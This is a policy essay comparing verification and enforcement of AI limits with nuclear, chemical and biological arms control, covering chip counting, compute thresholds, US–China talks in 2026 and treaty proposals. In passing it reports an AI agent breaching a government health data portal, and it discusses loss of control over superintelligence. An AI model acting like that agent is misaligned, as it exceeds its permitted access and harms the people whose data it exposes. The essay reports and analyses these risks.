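Accounting would in some ways be easier for chips than for plutonium. Chips can be counted individually and can carry serial numbers, so inspectors don't have to allow for a 1% measurement error. AI chips also come from very few factories. In the late Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each had monitors living beside the other's missile assembly plants. The monitors checked every exit for objects large enough to hold a banned missile but never went inside. Monitors at the gates of a chip factory could likewise count the chips coming out without learning how the factory works.

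Inspectors must find out what AI chips have been computing as well as count them, because the same chips can train a dangerous model or forecast the weather. A nuclear inspector who knows where all the plutonium is, by contrast, has done most of the job. Baker thinks that mechanisms built into the chips could provide this information without revealing a developer's data or software. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method that works from outside the chips. Equipment records a time-stamped digital fingerprint of all the data that enters or leaves a data centre, and the operator later has to show that the work it declared would have produced exactly that traffic. This is fairly close to the way nuclear inspectors use seals and cameras. Like the early safeguards in Iraq, it reveals nothing about sites that the inspectors don't know about.

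Baker's cautious optimism about AI rests on the nuclear record. In each of the three kinds of nuclear agreement he studied (non-proliferation treaties, limits on superpower arsenals and test bans), the strongest verification system in wide use has had no known major failure. He wants governments to prepare for AI by developing secure and affordable ways of checking chips, and by setting up a modest inspection system early so that they can expand it when they are ready. Nuclear verification grew in this way, from research reactors to all of a country's nuclear facilities.

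That record can't include cheating that nobody discovered, and Baker compiled it before Iran shut inspectors out. His optimism about AI also depends on technology that was still at the research stage when he wrote. But he answers the common objection that no great power would let foreigners near its most sensitive sites. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based and let each other's inspectors visit those bases, which were at least as sensitive as a data centre.

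### How many chips does a dangerous model need?

AI inspectors would need an equivalent of the "significant quantity" used in nuclear inspections. Governments might, for example, agree to limit training runs to 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations used to measure compute. Under President Biden's 2023 order, developers had to report models trained with more than this amount. The limit can be converted into a number of chips by assuming that each chip performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, that the developer gets 40% of that speed in practice, and that a run lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds.

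FLOP per chip = 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹

Chips needed = 10²⁶ ÷ (3.1 × 10²¹) ≈ 32,000

Inspectors would aim to notice if about 32,000 chips went missing or were used for undeclared work. If each chip and its cooling used 1.5 kilowatts, together they would draw about 48 megawatts, which is hard to hide from satellites and electricity companies.

The length of a training run could also be used to set a timeliness goal. It corresponds to the time a state needs to make bomb parts, because the developer has a finished model when the run ends. An inspector who came every three months could arrive just after a 90-day run had finished, so monthly visits would be safer. But a developer with three times as many chips could finish in 30 days, and anyone can copy the finished model almost at once. Continuous recording would therefore matter more than visits.

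The calculation so far assumes that algorithms stay the same, but researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the capability that needed 32,000 chips will need about 1,200 after three years (32,000 ÷ 3³). If they become six times as efficient each year, it will need about 150, which would draw about 0.2 megawatts and fit in a single room. Faster chips would reduce the number further.

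Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given performance is falling differ by a factor of ten, according to Tadepalli (2026) in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. A well-known estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) was that it halves every 8.4 months, with a range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites newer work by Ho and colleagues that puts the improvement at about sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes one way to check such figures by looking for new models that match the abilities of older ones with less training compute.

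*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates a total gain of about 3,360-fold over a decade, compared with 22,000-fold in earlier work. It also finds that most of the gain came from a few big changes in how developers design and train models, and that small training runs benefited much less than large ones. This helps inspectors slightly, because a rogue developer with few chips may not get the full benefit of methods that work best at large scale.

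| Yearly improvement | Basis | Chips needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | Slow end of the 2024 range | 5,600 |
| 2.3 times | 3,360-fold in ten years | 2,800 |
| 2.7 times | Halving every 8.4 months | 1,650 |
| 3 times | Round figure for illustration | 1,200 |
| 6 times | Newer estimate | 150 |

Even the slowest rate cuts the number of chips by more than four-fifths. The amount of material needed for a bomb has not fallen in a similar way. A skilled designer needs less plutonium than a beginner, and the American and IAEA figures differ by a factor of two, but a bomb always needs kilograms of material because of the physics of the chain reaction.

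How long counting chips would work as a method of verification depends on what governments are trying to prevent. Bengio and colleagues report that the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. While that continues, the most powerful models will come from enormous data centres, which inspectors will be able to find. If the danger comes mainly from building models more powerful than any before them, counting chips could work for a long time. If it comes from a fixed ability, such as helping an amateur to make a biological weapon, inspectors would have only a few years before a model with that ability could be built with too few chips to track.

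### Could governments keep lowering the limit?

The obvious remedy is to lower the limit as algorithms improve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an expert panel meet regularly to revise it. Whenever a new model matched the previous best with less compute, the difference would show the panel roughly how far to lower the limit. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission change the Act's compute thresholds without the full legislative process.

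This would keep the rule up to date, but it would also increase the inspectors' work. A limit that covered 1,200 chips would apply to many more organisations than one that covered 32,000, and most of the additional organisations would be doing harmless work. Rival powers might also find it harder to agree on each reduction than the Commission does, because the Commission has authority over the whole EU. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose their system as a way to pause AI development, and one of them works for the campaign group PauseAI, so they may be more willing than most governments to accept these drawbacks.

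Another remedy would be to slow the improvement in algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how inspectors might check limits on research, and warns that studies of verification could also show people how to evade those limits. Such limits would be much harder to check than a stock of chips, because researchers can come up with ideas anywhere, even if they may need a lot of compute to test them at full scale.

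### Objections to an "IAEA for AI"

Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, argue that IAEA methods depend on materials with unique, measurable signatures, tiny traces of which can expose a secret programme, whereas AI is essentially software. The usual reply, that inspectors can see and count the chips the software runs on, answers only half of this objection. Inspectors can find uranium particles on a wall long after the centrifuges have gone, but an ordinary chip keeps no lasting trace of the models it trained. If nobody recorded the training at the time, a later visit will probably reveal nothing.

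Afina and Lewis prefer the US Food and Drug Administration as a model. It reviews a manufacturer's evidence that a new drug is safe and effective before the drug can be sold. This could work well within one country, but China's government would have no reason to believe what an American regulator told it about American companies, which is the problem an inspectorate is meant to solve.

The AI Frontiers article that rejects the nuclear framework makes three further points about verification. The first is that AI has no scarce ingredient like plutonium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China despite American controls, and Chinese companies may eventually make equally good ones. Smuggling is a serious problem for any chip inventory, but it doesn't prove that inventories must fail. Export controls try to stop a country from getting chips,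 so its government has a strong reason to help smugglers. That incentive would be weaker under an agreement that let both sides keep and declare their chips, though a government that planned to cheat would still have it. Chinese-made chips would be less of a problem if China were a party to the agreement, because inspectors could count them too.

The article's second point, which Klyman and Piliero also make, is that anyone can copy a released model. There is no good reply to this objection. Inspectors would have to act before a model is released and check that developers guard it against theft. The IAEA has never had an equivalent problem, because plutonium can't be copied or sent over the internet.

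Third, a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees. This makes it harder to decide where a limit should be, but it might make the limit easier to police. If a state gains little by exceeding a limit by 10%, inspectors can concentrate on large violations and risk missing small ones. With plutonium, a few missed kilograms could be enough for a bomb. This advantage would disappear if one final step led to superintelligence and a permanent lead over everyone else, which the article considers possible but unproven.

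Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, objects that nobody has established a credible way AI could destroy the world, and that states won't act together until they agree on the threat. This explains well why no inspectorate exists, but it isn't evidence that one would fail. The objection also points to a weakness in the 10²⁶ figure, which has no scientific basis comparable to the knowledge of bombs behind the 8 kg figure for plutonium.

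Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, is more sympathetic. He thinks international inspectors provide valuable evidence, but notes that the IAEA relies on governments to act on it. He also expects any agreement to weaken when relations between the great powers worsen. He thinks it should aim to gain time for research on how to control advanced AI, rather than delay such systems forever. This aim is realistic, and a system that works for only a few years could still help achieve it. But Wasil imagines a secure international laboratory having 10, 30 or 50 years, and counting chips alone is unlikely to provide that much time if algorithms keep improving at anything like the rates in the table.

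### Who decides how much checking is enough?

No verification system catches every violation, so somebody has to decide how many it may miss. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, gives the example of early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed visits to suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert. Each reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, and the Soviet number also reflected a fear of spying.

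An invented example shows why seismologists could not have settled the argument. Suppose that 100 tremors a year look suspicious and ten of them are secret tests. If inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test when they visit one, three inspections have a 27% chance of finding at least one test and seven have a 53% chance. Seismologists could calculate these percentages, but whether 53% was enough depended on how much harm a few secret tests would do, how much the risk of exposure would deter Moscow, and what else the inspectors might see during their visits.

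Daley applies this to an agreement in which the United States and China would declare any training run above a set amount of compute. A joint technical body would compare records from the chips with inventories and ask to visit when something looked wrong. He calls this agreement a weaker bargain than a cap on capabilities, because each side would learn what the other was doing but neither would have to stop.

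Even so, he argues, solving one verification problem can make another worse. More detailed records would give each side more confidence, but they would also reveal more about how the other trains its models. If the two sides reduced the detail to protect those secrets, more doubt would remain, and domestic opponents of the agreement could use it to demand stricter checks. Better AI tools for analysing the records wouldn't solve this, because they would help spies extract secrets as well as help inspectors find violations.

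Methods that confirm how a chip was used without revealing the data would ease the conflict, which is why Baker makes them one of his two preparations. They probably wouldn't remove it, because knowing when a rival is training a very large model, and for how long, is valuable to a government even if it sees nothing else.

In 1963 the negotiators gave up on a complete ban on nuclear tests. The treaty signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which each side could detect from a distance, but still allowed underground tests. A similar AI agreement would cover only training runs too large to hide. It would need few intrusive inspections and could start early, but it would leave smaller runs unregulated, and those runs would produce more capable models as algorithms improved.

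## What political conditions made arms control possible, and does AI have them?

Good seismographs helped make the 1963 test ban possible, but so did a shared fear of nuclear war. Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed to the ban nine months after the Cuban missile crisis. Other agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons suggest that rivals accept limits only when the terms don't freeze one side's lead, they get something in return for restraint, both sides feel the danger, and the owners of private facilities will let inspectors in. The United States and China share part of the danger from AI, but in late 2026 they met few of the other conditions.

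### The Baruch Plan and the fear of a permanent lead

In March 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, an American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material. Countries would keep only harmless facilities, so anyone who found a national enrichment plant would know at once that the country was cheating. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the UN that June, added that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators.

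The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on whether controls or disarmament should come first. Baruch proposed that the controls be working before the United States gave up its bombs. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed banning and destroying the bombs first and working out controls later. Under the American plan, Soviet scientists would have stopped work and foreign surveyors would have mapped Soviet uranium while the Americans still had their weapons. If the plan had then collapsed, the United States would have kept its monopoly and learned a good deal about Soviet industry. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviets were doing.

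A fairer plan might also have failed, since Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 to build a Soviet bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (*International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021) conclude from these years that radical schemes can win wide support when a technology threatens everyone's survival, but that the support may be weak or cynical. Some American backers of the plan expected the Soviet Union to refuse and were content to let it take the blame.

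China is in a similar position on AI, and American policy is to keep it there. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that four days later Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, said China was probably "many years behind" in chips and American laboratories needed to keep their lead. A treaty that stopped all large training runs would leave American companies with more of the best chips and, if they are ahead, the best models. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, who says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which gives it another reason to refuse a freeze.

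China has consistently rejected three-way talks with the United States and Russia on reducing nuclear arsenals, arguing that its own is much smaller, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

Negotiators can sometimes get around the problem with unequal limits. The American–Soviet agreement of 1972 allowed the Soviet Union about 1,600 land-based long-range missiles and the United States 1,054, partly because American missiles had begun to carry several warheads each. An AI agreement could likewise allow China more chips to make up for their slower speed, or set a ceiling high enough for Chinese developers to reach. But Washington would then have to accept China partly catching up, which it designed its export controls to prevent.

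### What the NPT traded

India stayed out of the NPT largely because the treaty's terms favoured the five countries that already had the bomb. Most other governments accepted the unequal bargain because it offered them civilian technology, the promise of disarmament, and some assurance that their neighbours would not build bombs.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five security agreements and finds other examples of similar incentives to join. For example, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention and also trains specialists and supports peaceful chemistry. The paper also finds that the strongest countries tend to get extra influence. Of the 35 seats on the IAEA's Board of Governors, 13 go to countries with advanced nuclear technology.

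The promise of disarmament has been the weakest part of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but none of the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the treaty has given up its arsenal. A government asked to forgo frontier AI in return for the leading countries' promise to stop later would have good reason to doubt that promise.

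An AI version of the nuclear bargain would probably offer access to advanced models in exchange for a promise not to build them. This offer is harder to design because handing over a powerful model can mean handing over the dangerous capability itself. A supplier could keep the model on its own servers and block harmful requests, but it could then cut the customer off during a dispute. Countries that buy reactors also depend on foreign suppliers for fuel and parts, but they can store years' worth of fuel, while access to a model on someone else's servers can't be stored.

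This kind of bargain wouldn't settle anything between the United States and China either, since both would be among the privileged countries. The way the superpowers wrote the NPT is a more useful precedent. In 1967, during the Vietnam War, the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the treaty because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. Washington and Beijing might similarly agree to keep dangerous AI capabilities from third parties. Bessent has said future talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Neither country would have to slow its AI development, although both might have to stop their companies from releasing some models for anyone to download.

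### When both sides could be destroyed

The superpowers did not agree to limit their own arsenals while one was far ahead. By the late 1960s each could destroy the other even after a surprise attack, and more missiles would have made either side little safer. In 1972 they capped their missile forces and signed a treaty restricting missile defences. Although the treaty stopped governments from protecting their own people, it addressed the risk that a country able to block retaliation would be tempted to attack first.

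The same issue nearly derailed the last major round of Cold War arms talks. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared in 1985 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and in 1986 they discussed abolishing nuclear weapons. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* recounts that the talks broke down over Reagan's plan for a missile shield, which would have made the United States less vulnerable. The two countries still agreed a year later to eliminate an entire category of missiles, and in 1991 they signed START I, the first treaty to make deep cuts in long-range weapons.

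The United States and China could both be vulnerable to AI in this way, because an uncontrolled system could harm both, whichever country built it. But governments still disagree about whether such a system is possible, whereas everyone had seen what a nuclear bomb does. In the payoff model, a government holds back out of self-interest only if it believes the danger is large enough. In Shenzhen, Trump described AI as "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, which is not how Cold War leaders talked about hydrogen bombs.

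### Could the threat of sabotage replace nuclear deterrence?

Some strategists think the great powers are vulnerable in a different way, because their rivals can attack their data centres. Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, make this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Their theory, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, has four steps:

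1. A state tries to build superintelligence before anyone else.
2. Its rivals fear that it will either succeed and dominate them, or lose control of the system and endanger everybody.
3. Both outcomes threaten their survival, so they would rather sabotage the project than let it continue.
4. The first state expects the sabotage and doesn't make the attempt.

The sabotage could begin with spying and covert interference in training runs. If that failed, a rival could use cyberattacks against power supplies and cooling systems, and eventually missiles against the data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors believe the great powers are already in this position. They want governments to make it safer by explaining in advance how they would escalate, building large data centres far from cities, and letting inspectors confirm that a project is harmless.

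The comparison with nuclear deterrence has several weaknesses. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but nobody has defined what counts as a bid for AI dominance. Suppose a state would lose 1,000 units if a rival's project succeeded or went out of control, and 100 units in the fighting that followed an attack on it. If the attack were sure to stop the project, it would be worthwhile whenever the state put the chance of either outcome above 10%. A rival that put the chance at 2% might keep building because it saw nothing provocative in its project, while the state put it at 20% and prepared to attack. Each would be acting sensibly on its own estimate, and the result would be a war the builder had not expected.

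The incentives in a crisis are also different. A country with nuclear submarines can wait after an ambiguous warning because it can still retaliate later. But a country that plans to sabotage an AI project may have only a short time to act, so it has a reason to attack early if it is in doubt. The attack might also only delay the project, since engineers can keep copies of a model elsewhere and will remember the methods that worked.

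Supporters can reply that deterrence doesn't require certainty. A company might hesitate to spend tens of billions of dollars on a data centre if a foreign power had even a moderate chance of wrecking it. They can also note that states do attack technology they fear, as Israel and the United States did in Iran. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A missile attack on a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would be an act of war against a nuclear power, so a threat to launch one would be hard to believe. A threat of covert sabotage is more credible, but the damage would be easier to repair. The theory is a plausible warning about where a race could lead, but it is a poor substitute for an agreement. Its recommended safeguards would also require a fair amount of cooperation.

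Wang, who has since become Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people, VOA reports. If US and Chinese leaders came to believe this, both countries would have a reason to hold back even if neither could sabotage the other.

### Why only one of two weapons conventions has inspectors

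The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997. Both ban a whole class of weapons, and almost every country belongs to both, but they differ greatly in how anyone would detect a violation.

| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Members, in 2024 | 187 | 193 |
| Permanent body | A support unit set up with three full-time staff | The OPCW, with its own inspectors |
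| Routine checks | None; members send in yearly reports | Inspections of declared sites |
| If one member suspects another | Consultation | An inspection within hours, which the suspect can't refuse |

Between 1973 and 1991 the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, that employed more than 50,000 people. It made large quantities of anthrax and smallpox, some for use in long-range missiles. Wasil and colleagues note that other governments learned the programme's scale only when two of its senior scientists defected, in 1989 and 1992.

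Governments later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Its ambassador argued that a country could still hide work at undeclared sites, and American officials also worried about commercial secrets. Industry's attitude helps explain why the chemical convention has inspections and the biological one does not. Large American chemical companies took part in trial inspections and came to support the chemical convention, while drug companies feared that inspectors in their laboratories would expose valuable research. AI developers are more like the drug companies, because a visitor could write down the main ideas behind a model and leave with them.

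It is much easier to ban a weapon that generals don't particularly want, which gave the two conventions another advantage that AI lacks. President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, before there was any treaty, partly because his advisers doubted that they were of much military use. By 1990 the superpowers had also agreed to destroy most of their chemical weapons. The Soviet Union did want biological weapons, and it cheated on the biological convention on a huge scale. Both Washington and Beijing want advanced AI, for their economies as well as their armed forces, so an AI treaty without inspectors would be more likely to be broken as the biological convention was.

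### Who punishes a state that breaks the rules?

Inspectors can discover a violation but can't force a state to stop. An Iranian opposition group exposed secret nuclear work in 2002. The IAEA confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations and reported it to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran accepted limits and intrusive monitoring in return for sanctions relief. The United States left that deal in 2018, although inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying. As American sanctions returned, Iran gradually stopped complying, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

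Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wrote *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* (2025) during the bombing of Iran. He supports an international AI inspectorate and thinks computing supply chains would be easier to monitor than nuclear ones. But he points out that "bombs are still falling" even though the IAEA largely had the access and reputation for neutrality that such a body would need, and hardly anybody doubted its main findings about Iran.

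Brundage attributes part of the trouble to a "last mile" that inspectors couldn't easily see. They could measure how much uranium Iran had enriched but couldn't tell whether its leaders had decided to build a weapon, a question on which American and Israeli officials apparently disagreed. In AI, inspectors might keep track of the ten largest data centres and still miss a company's decision to switch off a safety feature that was slowing it down.

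The 2015 deal was meant to give diplomats time to deal with such a decision. Its limits kept Iran's breakout time, the time needed to produce enough material for a bomb, at about a year. Brundage thinks the corresponding time for some dangerous changes to an AI system could be hours or even seconds, though he stresses that nobody knows. No board of governors can meet that quickly. He hopes that trustworthy AI systems might eventually do some of the auditing, which would help only if both sides trusted the auditor.

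Iran's case is better evidence against relying on inspectors alone than against having inspectors. Brundage himself thinks the crisis might not have happened if the 2015 deal had survived. The deal broke down after a great power left it, which the inspectors could not prevent.

Enforcement is harder still when the suspect is a great power or its ally. Syria joined the chemical convention in 2013 and kept using chemical weapons. The OPCW eventually suspended some of Syria's rights, but Russia protected Syria with vetoes in the Security Council. The United States and China also have vetoes, so neither could expect the Council to punish the other for breaking an AI treaty. Baruch saw this problem in 1946, but no great power has accepted his solution.

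When two equal powers sign a treaty, the only real penalty for breaking it is that the other side may stop complying too. That threat worked for most of the life of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons. Then Russia blocked inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would still respect the limits. According to Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'*, the treaty expired in February 2026 with no agreed successor.

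Arms control is currently a weak model to copy. On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, and Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association in Washington, called the statement positive but said that "we need much more than rhetoric". A treaty followed the 1985 statement two years later, but American and Soviet negotiators were already meeting in Geneva when it was made, and no such talks were under way in 2026.

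### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The first concrete step on AI came out of trade talks. Teams led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, set up an AI dialogue and held its first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. After Trump and Xi met that week, both governments announced the dialogue and a "communication channel" for AI incidents.

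The US and China disagreed even about what to call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed on "super intelligence", but Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the Chinese state agency's report of the deal, called it artificial intelligence. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Trump had said before the summit that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, whereas Xi spoke of keeping AI "always under human control".

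On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The exchange could matter more than the channel itself, because each government would learn what the other considers dangerous. The next session was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026).

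At Shenzhen, Trump and Xi also reached an understanding about military AI. Bessent described it on television on 20 November, but VOA reports that neither government had put it in any written statement. He said both that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved. Only the first version clearly covers a drone choosing a single target. "Involved" is also vague, since it could describe an officer who approves a machine's recommendations every ten seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, welcomed the understanding but told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine unless governments specify which decisions people must make.

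By comparison, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House put the agreement in writing. It was narrower and had no means of verification either, but other governments could read it. An unwritten promise still has some value because a leader who breaks it risks embarrassment, but it is difficult to embarrass him if nobody can say exactly what he promised.

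### How does the AI channel compare with the 1963 hotline?

Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that reporters have compared the new channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". The original was a teleprinter. Messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis, and in June 1963 their governments signed a memorandum that specified the machines, the cable route and a backup radio link.

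| | Moscow–Washington hotline, 1963 | US–China AI channel, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Written terms | A signed memorandum with technical details | Short announcements by each government |
| Who is at each end | The two leaders, through staffed terminals | Not announced |
| When to use it | In an emergency, as the leaders judge | After an "incident", which neither side has publicly defined |
| What the sender knows | Usually, what its own forces have done | Perhaps very little, if a company's agents caused the incident |

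The last row describes the most serious difference. Kennedy could ask his generals where their aircraft were, but if an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, the White House might first hear about it from Beijing. An OpenAI agent has already breached an Australian government health data portal. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would therefore need to make their own companies report serious incidents before the two governments could agree on when to alert each other.

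The government receiving the call must also believe the caller. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it was unclear how either government would convince the other that such a break-in was an accident, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The company's logs might help, but they could also reveal how its systems work. The other government also has to answer the call, and the Chinese defence minister declined one from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

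The channel is still worth having because it takes little effort and neither side has to give up any advantage. However, the hotline's history doesn't show that a channel leads to limits. The test ban followed it by two months, but both came from the same frightening crisis. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another American think tank, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

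### Proposals for an AI treaty

Campaigners and researchers have drafted treaties anyway. In one that is among the mildest, Brundage suggests that governments agree on minimum safety and security standards and audit everyone with very large amounts of computing power, so that no developer has to abandon caution for fear that its rivals already have. He admits that standards acceptable to everyone might cover only the most extreme risks.

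In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what people must never do with it. With a few weeks left, governments had not done so. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. In November 2026, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US Congress, called for a ban and for an urgent pause in advanced AI development.

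The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone, published one of the most detailed drafts in 2025. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ used in the earlier calculation. On the same assumptions, about 320 chips could reach that limit in 90 days, so inspectors would have to monitor many ordinary businesses and universities. The draft would also restrict research into better algorithms.

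The institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. His proposal is candid about what enforcement could require, but the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites suggest that even a successful raid can leave the attackers knowing less than before about what remains.

Critics object that a ban would sacrifice some of AI's benefits. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that he would not permit rules that "destroy the tremendous potential of this technology", and a limit low enough to be safe on the institute's assumptions would certainly block some useful medicine and science. Critics also argue that a ban would mostly restrain the countries that obey it, giving a secret programme elsewhere a larger advantage than it would have in an open race. Nobody has a test for superintelligence, so governments would have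 to ban something measurable, such as compute, and hope it was a good enough substitute. Finally, a body strong enough to police the world's chips would itself hold a dangerous amount of power.

These objections are strong if the danger is small or distant. Someone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone will readily accept lost medicines and intrusive inspectors, so much of the disagreement about the treaty is about the risk. The objection about secret programmes doesn't depend on the level of risk, and supporters can answer it only with verification that both sides trust.

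In 2024 Otto Barten, who runs the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, suggested a conditional treaty to get round the disagreement. Governments would agree now to halt the riskiest training if their own AI safety institutes later found that a loss of control was close. A government that considers the danger imaginary would expect to give up almost nothing by signing, and a government that fears the danger would get a commitment before the race became more desperate. The United States and China would still have to decide whose evidence counts and who announces that a loss of control is close. They have not yet settled what counts as an incident for their incident channel.

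## Would a scientific panel like the IPCC work for AI?

A treaty that takes effect when a loss of control over AI is close needs someone rival governments trust to judge when it is close. On climate, governments share the scientific advice of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Two bodies now do a similar job for AI, and both work much faster than the IPCC. But they save time partly by not having government officials approve the summary line by line, a step that gives governments a stake in the IPCC's conclusions.

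### How the IPCC writes a report

The IPCC's members are 195 governments, but scientists write its assessments. A major report takes six steps:

1. Experts draft an outline, which governments amend and approve.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the IPCC's elected bureau chooses among them. The IPCC doesn't pay them.
3. The authors write a first draft, and outside experts comment on it.
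4. They write a second draft, on which governments comment as well. The authors have to answer every comment.
5. They finish the chapters and a short summary for policymakers, and governments comment on the summary again.
6. Government delegates go through the summary line by line, with the lead authors in the room, until nobody objects. They accept the long chapters without renegotiating them.

For the IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, 234 scientists drew on more than 14,000 publications and dealt with 78,007 comments. The report came out nearly four years after the IPCC approved its outline. The full assessment cycle, which also covered the effects of warming and ways to limit it, ran from 2015 to 2023.

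The IPCC uses a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "extremely likely" at least 95%. A separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, reflects how good the evidence is and how far experts agree about it. Readers can therefore compare what successive reports conclude about a question, such as whether people are warming the planet.

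| Report | What the IPCC concluded about human influence |
|---|---|
| 1990 | Clear detection was unlikely for a decade or more |
| 1995 | The evidence suggested a "discernible" influence |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases had likely caused most of the recent warming |
| 2007 | Very likely |
| 2013 | People were extremely likely to be the main cause |
| 2021 | Human influence was "unequivocal" |

The approval session gives governments a stake in the result. In 1995 Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted any firm statement about human influence, and delegates settled on "discernible" after a long argument. The word was weak, but a government that had accepted it could no longer easily claim that scientists had found nothing. Approval also lets governments remove what they dislike. In 2014 they cut figures showing emissions by country income group from a summary, because some feared that other countries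 would use the figures against them in negotiations. The figures stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read.

### Two bodies for AI

In 2018 Canada and France announced an AI panel modelled on the IPCC, but it became the Global Partnership on AI, a looser forum. Eric Schmidt and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, called for an AI equivalent of the IPCC in 2023. A UN advisory body made a similar proposal a year later, according to The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024).

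The International AI Safety Report was the first to start. The countries at the 2023 Bletchley summit asked for it, and the British government commissioned it and houses its secretariat in the UK AI Security Institute, according to the report's Office of the Chair. Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Governments nominate advisers, but Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over the text. The first full report came out in January 2025. The second came out in February 2026 and was still the current edition in late 2026.

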